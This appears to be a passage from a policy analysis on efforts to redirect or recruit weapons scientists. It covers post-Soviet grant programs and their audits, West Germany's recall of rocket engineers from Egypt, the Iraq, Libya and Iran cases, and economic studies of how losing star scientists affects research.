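The interviewers also told respondents that the study would evaluate Western programs of support for Russian science. Grantees might have played down any interest in Iran out of gratitude. Scientists still hoping for a grant had some reason to sound tempted, since the programs existed to remove that temptation. Either response would widen the gap in reported interest between the two groups.

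The survey also missed the people with the most dangerous skills. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so all 602 respondents came from "open" institutes and university departments that did some civilian research. In 2004 Gerber and Ball got 600 interviews in eleven closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees ask the questions. They left those answers out of their 2008 analysis of professional attitudes because of that irregular procedure, although the results on that subject looked very similar.

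### What stated willingness can show

Most of the fifth of scientists who said they would consider a job in a country such as North Korea would presumably never have gone, because they would have needed an offer, permission to leave, and a family willing to move or be left behind. Some of those who told an interviewer they would not consider such a job might have accepted one for enough money.

Scientists' answers can depend as much on how researchers ask. In the survey, Ball found that respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others use their research, and most approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. In earlier focus groups that she and Gerber held with ISTC-funded physicists, two of the four groups rejected the idea that scientists have any such responsibility. One compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever the client pays for.

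So the share of scientists who said they were willing is a poor forecast of how many would leave. The difference between groups is more informative, if the grants caused it, but how much it matters depends on how many people a foreign recruiter needs. Suppose that the survey's percentages held for weapons designers, that each person decides independently, and that the recruiter needs only one person. If three people have a particular skill, the chance that at least one is willing is about 58% without grants and 32% with them. If thirty people have it, the chance is practically 100% without grants and still about 98% with them. Halving the number of willing scientists therefore barely protects a common skill, though it does a lot to protect a rare one. The grants would help more against a recruiter who needs a whole team, which is harder to assemble, as the history of biological weapons programs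 suggests.

This supports putting the money into the few people with the rarest skills. That holds even though the survey found weapons scientists no more willing than others to sell their skills, because they are worth paying for the damage that one of them could do.

### What a $500 grant did

Ganguli's study has a much stronger design, although it covers a different group of scientists. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union. He created the International Science Foundation to do this, and it began by giving individuals emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time. According to Ganguli's working paper, more than 26,000 people received one, so these grants cost only about $13 million.

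Soros wanted to distribute the money quickly, so the foundation used a simple rule. Any applicant with at least three publications since 1988 in qualifying journals got the grant, provided they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and signed a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research. The foundation did not monitor recipients afterwards.

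The rule let Ganguli compare nearly identical scientists. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have had two articles in 1992 and one older article. The one whose older article came out in 1988 qualified, while the one whose older article came out in 1987 did not. The year of one old article has little to do with talent or ambition, so later differences between scientists just on either side of the cutoff are probably due to the money. Not everyone who qualified applied, and a few recipients in the records seem not to have qualified, so Ganguli used the cutoff to predict each scientist's chance of having a grant and estimated the grant's effect from those predictions.

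The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff. It also kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow, where other jobs and funding were scarcer. It reduced emigration only in Moscow, where leaving was cheaper and easier. Ganguli (2017), the published version of the paper, raises the count of grantees to over 28,000 and finds that the effects lasted.

The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share among their research teams. These grants also increased the team leaders' publications, but seem to have made the leaders more likely to emigrate. Ganguli had anticipated that money could make scientists either more or less likely to leave. It can feed a family until things improve, or it can pay for a visa and a plane ticket. A productive team also gives its leader a better record to show a foreign university.

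Ganguli studied basic researchers, not bomb designers, and could see only what they published. She counted scientists as still in science if they published anything later, and as emigrants if a publication carried a foreign address. A physicist who had moved to a secret laboratory in Tehran would therefore look the same in her data as one who had quit to open a shop. The study shows that in 1993 a very small payment could decide whether a scientist stayed in science, which the redirection programs had to assume, but it can't show that grants prevented sales of weapons knowledge. Ganguli attributes the large effect to the lack of any other funding, so the same $500 would have done much less once salaries recovered.

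### The 2007 audit

Russia's economy had grown by about 6% a year since 1998 when, in 2007, GAO examined who was still getting the Energy Department's money. Its auditors chose 207 of the 929 IPP projects by judgment, to cover a range of places, sizes and laboratories, and found usable payment records for 97. Those 97 projects had paid 6,453 people.

Of the people paid on the 97 projects, 3,472, or 54%, had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. In 58 of the projects, the share with such experience fell short of the department's 60% minimum. On a project to build a high-power accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had claimed none. The department approved another project with 27 named participants but ended up paying 152, and the auditors found no sign that it had checked the additional people. One laboratory official was sure that a Russian institute studying microorganisms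 employed former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited, the project's leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever done biological weapons work, and the department canceled the project.

The auditors also counted 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes told them that the program helped to attract and keep young scientists who might otherwise have gone to the West. An institute with weapons skills could therefore use American money to train its next generation. Livermore officials defended paying young scientists by saying that older colleagues can pass weapons expertise on to them. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify paying each new generation indefinitely.

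The job figures were weaker still. The department said that IPP had helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but 898 of these were part-time. An official at a large American company calculated the number of jobs he reported by dividing the company's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer in its Moscow office. An institute credited with 350 jobs could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. A project on thorium reactor fuel supported over 500 workers while it had American funding, but no more than 12 still worked on it when the auditors asked.

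The Energy Department replied in November 2007 that GAO had drawn an unbalanced picture from a sample that GAO itself said could not represent the whole program. It said that payment agents' records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience, and that those participants had received most of the money. It added that American agencies gave little weight to what institute staff said when asked directly about weapons work. The department defended including young scientists because projects sometimes needed them to succeed, and older scientists might not have joined without them. It defended counting part-time jobs because they tied former weapons scientists to civilian work. It also said that GAO had turned down further documents about the institute with 350 jobs, and that the department had since confirmed that figure.

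GAO answered that its count of weapons scientists came from payment records and project data, not interviews. It doubted that the department could have analyzed every project's records in the time it had to comment, and the department had not shared its new evidence on the jobs. GAO also pointed out that a scientist with a part-time civilian job might spend the rest of the week on weapons research.

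The department's objection to the 54% figure had some merit. The payment records contain what participants declared about themselves, and some real weapons scientists probably left the form blank because their country discouraged such declarations. People who declared weapons experience also received more, about $5,000 each on average, compared with about $2,900 for those who didn't. The number of young participants is harder to dispute because it comes from dates of birth. The department's best defense was that nobody could find out by asking who had worked on weapons, but that implies the department often couldn't know whether it was paying weapons scientists.

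### What leaked

Few cases are known of Soviet weapons scientists helping foreign programs, and no exodus on the scale forecast in 1992 has come to light. Late that year, Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists and relatives at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The ISTC had not yet paid its first grant, so exit controls, rather than ISTC funding, kept this group from leaving.

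The most worrying case came to light in November 2011, when the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with a system for setting off high explosives. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons program. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help it make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and he lectured there on explosion physics. News reports identified him as a former Soviet weapons specialist. The redirection programs were already running when he went to Iran, and his case shows how much can depend on one person with a rare skill.

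Russian scientists can pass on their skills without emigrating, by teaching foreign students in Russia or advising foreign clients from home. Grants that keep them in the country do little to stop this. In 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on a technical university in St. Petersburg that had taught Iranian students, accusing it of helping Iran's missile program. Training a country's own students may be more dangerous than moving there to work for it, since successful nuclear states rarely relied on foreign recruits. Congress did bar IPP from funding any institute or scientist found to have had contacts about weapons of mass destruction with a "country of proliferation concern", so an institute that wanted American money had a reason not to take students from those countries.

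The small number of known cases doesn't prove that the grants worked. Russia watched its weapons scientists and could stop them from leaving, and many of those most eager to go had Western offers. Some cases must also have stayed secret. By 2007 even the Energy Department thought the danger of mass migration had passed, although it still worried about "targeted recruitment". After a RAND study, it had lowered its estimate of the number at risk from 60,000 to about 35,000.

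The grants probably did the most good in the late 1990s, when a few thousand dollars could decide whether a scientist stayed or left. Many of the institute officials GAO interviewed said the money really helped then. The case that the grants helped after about 2000 is much weaker. In 2007, staff at 14 of the 22 institutes said that salaries now arrived regularly and that anyone was unlikely to move to a hostile state.

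### The end of the partnership

By then the State Department had a way to end its support. Institutes that could pay their staff regularly and raise money elsewhere "graduated" from the science centers. The Energy Department had no such test, and it was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department regarded as graduates. It had also extended IPP to Iraq and Libya, which a senior official described as a way to keep the program relevant.

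Russian officials wanted the assistance to end. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO in July 2007 that IPP was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no proliferation risk. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC, which later moved its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan. Four powers had set up the ISTC mainly because of Russia, which had by far the most weapons scientists. When Russia left, Western governments lost a regular way to meet those scientists and see where they worked.

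The Ukrainian center lasted longer as an American project. On January 7, 2026, nearly four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum ordered departments to leave 66 bodies as soon as possible, including the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. It gave no reason specific to the center. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the State Department said the organizations on the list were redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests. The list did not include the ISTC, the center that Russia had left.

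## Can scientists be drawn out of a weapons program that is still running?

German specialists were recruited in 1945 after their country lost the war, and Soviet specialists after the state that paid them collapsed. A government still in power can keep paying its weapons scientists, watch them, and punish those who leave or the relatives they leave behind. Foreign recruiters have tried to draw such scientists out anyway. In the early 1960s West Germany tried to get its own citizens back from another country's program, which was easier than recruiting a rival's citizens.

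### German engineers in Egypt

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, wanted missiles that could reach Israel, but the Soviet Union would not sell him any. According to NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*, Egypt turned instead to rocket specialists at a research institute in Stuttgart, chiefly Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke. They had reasons to be interested. West Germany had agreed not to build missiles with a range above 32 kilometers, and Riegler (2014), in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“*, describes their institute as hampered by too many funders and unclear responsibilities. It was the specialists who made the first approach, in 1959, according to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations. Egypt gave them huge salaries and luxurious housing.

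The rocket team was small. Riegler puts it at 20 Germans at most, and Bergman at about 35 scientists and technicians. Several hundred more Germans and Austrians built jet aircraft in other Egyptian factories, and press reports often counted the two groups together. Sänger said in an interview relayed by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt* that only about three really skilled West German space scientists remained in Egypt, along with about a dozen of lower standing.

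Sänger said "remained" because he had already left. In October 1961 the West German government asked the Stuttgart group to come home, and the transport minister, whose ministry subsidized the institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved in the Egyptian work. Sänger gave up his job in Cairo and in 1963 took a new chair in space technology in West Berlin. The others moved to Cairo permanently and worked under Pilz. The minister's demand deprived Egypt of its most eminent recruit, but it also gave the others less reason to return to West Germany.

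In July 1962 Egypt test-fired four missiles and then paraded its rockets through Cairo. Weeks later the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, got hold of a letter in which Pilz had listed the parts needed for 900 missiles. The Mossad's director, Isser Harel, saw that the guidance systems barely worked and that Egypt could not fix them without the Germans, so he planned to kidnap or kill the Germans.

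In September 1962 Mossad agents lured Heinz Krug, who ran the team's purchasing company in Munich, to a meeting and smuggled him to Israel. Bergman recounts that Krug told his interrogators a great deal and offered to return to Munich as their agent, but Harel had him shot. A parcel bomb meant for Pilz blinded his secretary that November, and another killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory. In early 1963 Swiss police arrested two men for threatening Goercke's daughter to make her father come home. The arrests caused a scandal, and Israeli prime minister David Ben-Gurion, who wanted good relations with West Germany, forced Harel out.

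The attacks did not drive everyone out of the rocket factory. Pilz, the man the Mossad most wanted to stop, stayed until June 1965, about a year after his original contract ended. The threats may even have kept some people in Egypt, since Krug had vanished in Munich, not Cairo. The agency's *Bonn Refuses to Guarantee Safety of German Scientists Leaving Egypt* reports that Pilz demanded a guarantee of safety for anyone who returned, an expression of regret from Israel, and a life pension for his secretary. The Interior Ministry answered that it could not guarantee anyone's safety because the individual states controlled the police.

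### Bonn's offers

West German officials said they had no legal means of stopping citizens from taking jobs abroad. The Foreign Ministry did not want a law against the scientists, fearing it would push Arab states into recognizing East Germany. Riegler cites the record of a Chancellery meeting on March 26, 1963, at which Hans Globke, the chancellor's chief aide, suggested finding the scientists other work because the constitution made legislation unlikely. The aim was to redirect West Germany's own citizens who were working in another state's program. Austria's foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, considered something similar for the Austrians who were building Egypt's aircraft engines. He planned to ask the nationalized industries whether they could tempt a few of them home, and told the cabinet this would be easier if Austrian tax law let them bring their money back.

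Some officials in Bonn doubted that withdrawing the Germans would achieve anything. They argued that Nasser would replace the Germans with experts from the Soviet bloc, and that Moscow would gain influence in Egypt.

The offers seem to have reached the engineers in the autumn of 1964. The agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* relayed unconfirmed reports that Bonn and other Western governments were quietly arranging better-paid jobs elsewhere. Two of about ten German rocket scientists had left, and about 120 people at an aircraft factory, 60% of its staff, had given notice that they would leave at the end of the year. The Junkers company in Munich said it had already hired several missile experts who did not want to extend their contracts.

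The vacancies then filled again. The agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* counted more than 120 new German arrivals since early December, roughly as many as had been expected to leave. About 60 technicians reportedly went despite efforts by the United States to stop them and by West German aircraft firms to keep their staff from accepting. When Goercke and four others left, colleagues who stayed denied that higher salaries had lured anyone away. They also said that two Germans applied for every vacant job, according to the agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt*. These colleagues had an interest in seeming irreplaceable to Bonn and easy to replace in Cairo, but the new arrivals support their claim that vacancies were easy to fill, at least for technicians.

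The senior people were harder to replace. At least 80 Germans from the rocket and aircraft programs went home within five months in 1965. The agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo* attributed the departures to low morale after Bonn decided to open diplomatic relations with Israel, Egypt's lack of hard currency to pay them, and money from the West German government and industry. After Pilz left, no German held a senior post in the missile program. The New Zealand Press Association's *Rocket Speed-Up In Egypt* reported that about 40 foreign experts were at work by January 1966, down from 65 a year earlier. A German-American had taken over from Pilz, and Egypt had bought precision instruments from East Germany, as Bonn's skeptics had predicted it might.

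Nobody can separate the effect of the job offers from the effect of Egypt's shortage of money. Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian who led the engine team, wrote in his memoirs that in early 1964 Egypt had already lost interest in hurrying the work because it was running out of foreign currency. A decent job at home was enough to draw away an engineer whose contract was ending and whose pay was in doubt, and West German industry could provide one.

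Egypt canceled the program in 1967 without having put any of these missiles into service. In a book reviewed in Middle East Quarterly's *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007), Owen Sirrs, an American defense intelligence analyst, called the Germans the program's "center of gravity" and concluded that their repatriation, together with Israeli coercion, crippled it. But the program was in poor shape before they left. In an estimate of December 1963, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), American intelligence predicted that any missile Egypt could soon deploy would carry at most 500 pounds and miss by 5 to 10 miles, and called its military value "trifling". NTI blames the program's failure on guidance problems that nobody could solve. The departures probably removed Egypt's last chance of solving them, but the program was not on course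 to succeed even before then.

Recruiting weak staff out of a rival program can help the program if it replaces them with better people. By March 1965, Austrian diplomats reported, Israeli officials were saying privately that Brandner's team was not as good as they had long assumed, and that Israel would gain nothing if Nasser replaced it with a competent one, perhaps from East Germany. Abba Eban, then acting head of the foreign ministry, thought it clumsy to hire away or eliminate the Austrians, since that would stop Nasser from wasting his money. He preferred that Nasser build bad aircraft rather than buy good ones abroad.

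### Iraq and Libya

In Iraq the scientists were citizens of a dictatorship, and the United States mainly wanted information from them. In autumn 2002, as the United States threatened war, American diplomats drafted a UN resolution with a clause that would let weapons inspectors interview Iraqis abroad, help their families travel, and exclude Iraqi observers from the interviews. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) quoted the clause in a letter urging senators to support a companion bill. The Security Council adopted the clause in November, with little change, as part of Resolution 1441.

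The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* (2003) describes a Senate bill offering permanent residence to up to 500 scientists and their families if the scientists had worked on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and would share what they knew. Joseph Biden, one of the bill's sponsors, praised people with "the courage to betray" Saddam Hussein's weapons programs. The Senate passed a first version just before it adjourned for 2002, too late for the House to act. It unanimously passed a second version on March 20, 2003, one day after the American attack on Iraq began. The House sent that version to a committee, and it never became law.

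The interviews abroad did not happen either. On March 7 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that it was hard to free witnesses from pressure inside Iraq and that he intended to request interviews outside the country soon. The inspectors withdrew less than two weeks later. Iraqis also had a recent warning about defecting. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, had fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to inspectors. He went home the following year after being promised a pardon and was dead within days.

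The offer had another flaw, which became clear only after the invasion. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear weapons program. The visa rewarded revelations, so a scientist who truthfully said this had little to trade, and officials might have thought the scientist was lying out of loyalty to the regime.

After Saddam fell, the United States reversed its policy and tried to keep the scientists in Iraq. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* reported a State Department program of at least $22 million to employ former weapons researchers on peaceful work. It quoted Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological terrorism, as saying that Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs in weapons work. The Energy Department also funded projects through IPP, its program for former Soviet scientists. By May 2007, according to GAO, IPP had approved 29 projects and spent about $2.7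 million on its Iraqi work, or about $93,000 per project. The projects included studies of radon exposure, radioactive contamination in Baghdad's watershed, and salt-tolerant wheat. Officials kept them short because of the violence and conceded that most had no commercial prospects. The spending was enough to keep in touch with some scientists but not to support a thousand of them through a civil war.

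Libya's government agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and it remained in power. The Energy Department thought about 200 Libyan scientists knew enough to be a proliferation risk, but Libya had made clear it would keep paying them. The department therefore concentrated on converting facilities, including the former nuclear research center at Tajura, where scientists were to study desalination and water chemistry. Of the $934,000 it had spent on Libya by May 2007, $910,000 went to its own laboratories in the United States and about $24,000 reached Libya. GAO objected because a law limited the laboratories' share of the program's money to 35%. The salaries Libya paid probably did more for nonproliferation than the American projects. A state that abandons a program by choice can redirect its own scientists, and foreign money adds little beyond contact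 with them and some assurance that their work has changed.

### Iran

Iran did not abandon its nuclear work, and its scientists had families in the country. In 2007 American newspapers reported that the CIA had spent about two years trying to persuade Iranian scientists and officers to defect. The effort, known as the Brain Drain, had reportedly won over fewer than six well-placed people, none of whom had a full view of the nuclear program.

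The best-known case is that of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian specialist in radioactive isotopes who disappeared in June 2009 on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in contradictory videos, saying in one that American agents had kidnapped him and in another that he was studying freely in the United States. In July 2010 he went to Iran's interests office in Washington and flew home. American officials said that he had come willingly, that the CIA had set aside about $5 million for him, and that he may have gone back out of fear for his wife and young son in Iran. Iran welcomed him as a hero, then imprisoned him, and hanged him in August 2016 for passing secrets to the United States. Iranian scientists who later considered an American offer could see what had happened to someone who accepted one and changed his mind.

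Others were killing Iran's scientists during the same years. Four died in attacks between January 2010 and January 2012. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and was running Iran's atomic energy organization within three months. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, long regarded as the leader of Iran's nuclear weapons research, on a road outside Tehran. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, notes that Israel did not publicly claim responsibility but sees little doubt that it was involved. In June 2025 Israel openly killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, during a twelve-day war.

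Rehman compares Fakhrizadeh's death with an American plan of December 1944. Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, attended a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to shoot Heisenberg if he hinted that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. Berg heard no such hint and did not shoot. Germany was nowhere close, so killing Heisenberg would not have delayed a bomb.

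Estimates of how much time the killings of Iranian scientists bought run from months to years. According to an Israeli assessment reported in early 2021, Fakhrizadeh's death had lengthened the time Iran needed for a bomb from about three and a half months to two years. Yet within days of the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law to step up uranium enrichment, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Work on the weapon itself may have slowed while the supply of enriched uranium grew. After the June 2025 killings, Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that losing the whole group at once had set Iran back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American nonproliferation official, expected less qualified people to finish the work eventually, because the plans would survive and universities would keep producing PhDs.

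Much of the disagreement concerns quantities that outsiders cannot see. Under the earlier delay formula with λ = 0.5, if the remaining design work would have taken a year, losing scientists who supplied 80% of the program's effective research labor adds about 15 months, while losing those who supplied 30% adds a little over two months. Iran keeps its staffing secret, so an analyst can defend either figure. Analysts also differ over whether to count the time until Iran has enough enriched uranium or the time until it has a working weapon, and scientists like Fakhrizadeh matter mainly for the second. In 2025 the killings also came in the same days as air strikes on the enrichment plants. American estimates of the total delay ranged from a few months to two years, with no separate figure for the deaths.

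The higher estimates can be right only if the dead scientists had skills that nobody else in Iran shared and had trained no successors. The first condition may well hold for a few of them. The second is hard to believe, because the program had known since 2010 that someone was killing its scientists and had every reason to spread their knowledge.

### The 2022 proposal for Russian scientists

More than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On April 28 the Biden administration asked Congress for $33 billion in aid connected with the war and, in the same request, proposed making it easier for Russians with a master's or doctoral degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to immigrate. The relevant fields included artificial intelligence, semiconductors, robotics and cybersecurity. Like the 1992 act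 for Soviet scientists, the proposal waived the need for a job offer and sponsorship from an American employer, but it did not require any link to weapons work.

Congress left the proposal out of the roughly $40 billion aid law that it passed in May. By early 2025, Rehman writes, data showed that the vast majority of these emigrants had settled in Central Asia or in neighboring countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Europe and America were unwilling to give them visas. Russia then drew many of its specialists back by offering draft deferments and cheap mortgages in exchange for work on military research and development. They had left without any American inducement, but the United States missed the chance to make their departure permanent.

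Passing the proposal would probably have had little direct effect on Russian weapons design, because people in secret institutes need permission to travel and few of them can have been among the software engineers who left. It would have affected the wider pool of technical workers from which Russia later staffed its military research.

### What made leaving possible

The Germans in Egypt and the Russians of 2022 were free to leave, so they mainly needed a place to live and work. Timing also mattered a good deal. West German firms hired the engineers as their contracts ran out, while Congress did not act in the months when the Russians were deciding where to settle. Iraqi and Iranian scientists needed a way out of the country before a job or visa could help them. Amiri got out on a pilgrimage, and the Iraqis might have left through a UN inspection, but both routes depended on a government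 that could block them.

Leaving relatives behind can undo a successful defection, as Amiri's case suggests. The Iraqi measures therefore included families in both the interviews and the visas. Rehman recommends the same for a small number of leading foreign AI specialists, so that Chinese or Russian intelligence services cannot threaten their relatives. In the Egyptian affair, the side that wanted Goercke out threatened his family. The threat led to a Swiss court case but did not make him leave, and he stayed for well over a year.

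The Egyptian program depended on perhaps a dozen people whom it could not replace with Egyptians, so losing a handful at the top did damage that the later arrival of 120 technicians could not repair. Iran had a generation of its own physicists to replace the ones who died. This difference makes the success against Egypt hard to repeat against a serious rival. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never relied on foreigners, which implies that the programs easiest to draw scientists out of, those that depend on outsiders, were already the least likely to succeed.

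## How much does a field lose when its best scientists leave?

*Brain drain*, the emigration of skilled people from a country, usually happens when something else is already going wrong there, so a later fall in research is weak evidence of how much the emigrants had contributed. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) traced the publications of 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 of whom emigrated after the Soviet Union broke up. Its averages imply that those who stayed published about 23% fewer papers a year between 1992 and 2008 than between 1978 and 1991. The loss of eminent colleagues may explain some of this decline, but the stayers' salaries had also collapsed. American mathematicians in the same data published about 16% fewer papers a year, probably in part because everyone in the sample had been active before 1990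 and was getting older.

Research topics also rise and fall on their own. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed thousands of narrow topics in the life sciences, some of which had lost a leading scientist. On average, publications on the topics that lost a leader had peaked about two years before the death. Publications on similar topics whose leaders lived peaked at the same point and then fell faster, so a decline after a leader's death doesn't by itself show that the death caused it.

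Economists get around these problems by looking for losses of scientists that had nothing to do with how the research was going, and comparing the affected people or topics with similar unaffected ones.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

On April 7, 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a new law forced "civil servants who are not of Aryan descent" into retirement. German professors were civil servants, and universities lost about 18% of their mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals in several studies. The Nazis chose whom to expel mostly by ancestry, regardless of the state of a department's research, and some departments lost eminent people while others lost nobody. The differences that later developed between departments are therefore a fair measure of what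 the dismissed scientists had contributed.

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* uses records on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Surprisingly, it finds no sign that the professors who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues in their department, even very good ones. An early version, Waldinger (2009), also examined people who had written papers with the dismissed scientists and found strong effects on their productivity. Professors apparently depended more on their co-authors, who might well work in another city, than on colleagues in their own department.

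Doctoral students had no research partners elsewhere to rely on. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) uses the expulsions to estimate how a mathematics department's quality affected its doctoral students. An improvement of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and a clearly better one, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. Students who lost a highly cited supervisor suffered most.

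*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its physical capital. The loss from the dismissals persisted, while the loss from the bombing faded. Losing star scientists did the most harm.

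The departments declined in importance even though the scientists who stayed kept up their work. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarizes Waldinger's explanation, which is that the departments hired weaker people afterwards. Much of the damage therefore came through the next generation, in poorly trained students and weaker successors. But the regime had also shrunk its own hiring pool by barring Jewish scholars from its universities, which a rival losing scientists to a recruiter would not normally do.

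The comparison with bombing applies more narrowly than its fame suggests. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that a university can easily buy ordinary laboratory equipment again. A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to replace. Still, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, concluded that Ukrainian research output fell after the Russian invasion more because of the loss of people than because of the destruction of buildings.

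### Deaths of star scientists

The Nazis expelled many scientists at once, whereas scientists usually die one at a time, which leaves the rest of the system as it was. Azoulay and colleagues used grants, citations, patents and prizes to identify 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About 40% of the deaths were sudden.

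The economists then had to define each star's field without using citations or collaborations, which were among the things they wanted to study. They used an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine that finds related articles by subject keywords and by words in titles and abstracts. Each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death formed a subfield with its related articles, giving 3,076 subfields. One was built around a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. For comparison, the economists used 31,142 subfields built around papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journal and year as the deceased stars' papers and had similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C.

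After a star died, publications in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so their decline reduced its output by a little over 2%, while the increase from other scientists added between 7% and 8%. Output rose by about 5% overall, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. These figures leave out the star's own papers. Both effects grew with time, and after five years the other scientists had fully made up for the co-authors' decline.

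The newcomers' output of papers that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise. Most newcomers came from outside the subfield and drew on a different literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a star. Entry was weaker where the star's old collaborators formed a close-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals.

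These results look much more encouraging than the German ones, but they measure the loss to a subfield rather than to a department. Anyone in the world can join a subfield of biology, so somebody in Toronto or Osaka may fill the gap left by an American star. A German physics department could hire only people who were willing and permitted to work there. For a state trying to make a rival fall behind, the German departments are the closer parallel. For anyone who wants to delay a capability worldwide, the American subfields are a warning, because newcomers replaced the star's contribution and may have improved on it. A dominant scientist can also hold a field to the wrong approach, so removing one might help a rival, much as Abba Eban feared that hiring away Nasser's mediocre engineers might.

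### What the receiving country gained

A recruiter may speed up its own work by more than it slows the rival's. The chemists who fled Hitler are the best-documented case. Moser and colleagues counted 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, of whom the Nazis dismissed 93. Twenty-six of the 93 later worked in the United States, and 13 of those 26 took out American patents.

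The American patent office sorts inventions into classes by technology. Moser and colleagues studied the 166 classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented, comparing the 60 that included an émigré's patent with the 106 that did not. They counted American inventors' patents, excluding the émigrés' own. The average rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each class and other differences, they estimated that the émigrés' arrival had raised American patenting in their fields by 31%.

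Moser and colleagues checked whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to grow. They predicted where the émigrés would be active from the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them was choosing topics with an American career in mind. This gave a much larger estimate, 71%. They think the simpler method understated the effect because anti-Semitic employers had kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields. But the results were less precise when they allowed each class to have its own earlier trend, and some of these checks suggested that the original estimates were too high.

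The 26 professors should not get all the credit for the gain, because many younger German chemists came too and tended to work in the same fields. The account of how the gain came about seems solid. The émigrés drew in new people, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, while established American inventors did not become more productive. The émigrés' American co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, so a government that recruited chemists in 1933 would have waited a long time for the full benefit.

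Soviet mathematicians had a very different effect on their American hosts. Isolation had led the two countries to specialize in different fields of mathematics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When 336 of them moved to the United States, they brought heavy competition to some Americans and almost none to others. Borjas and Doran measured how much the earlier work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians had overlapped with Soviet specialties, and compared how their output changed after 1992.

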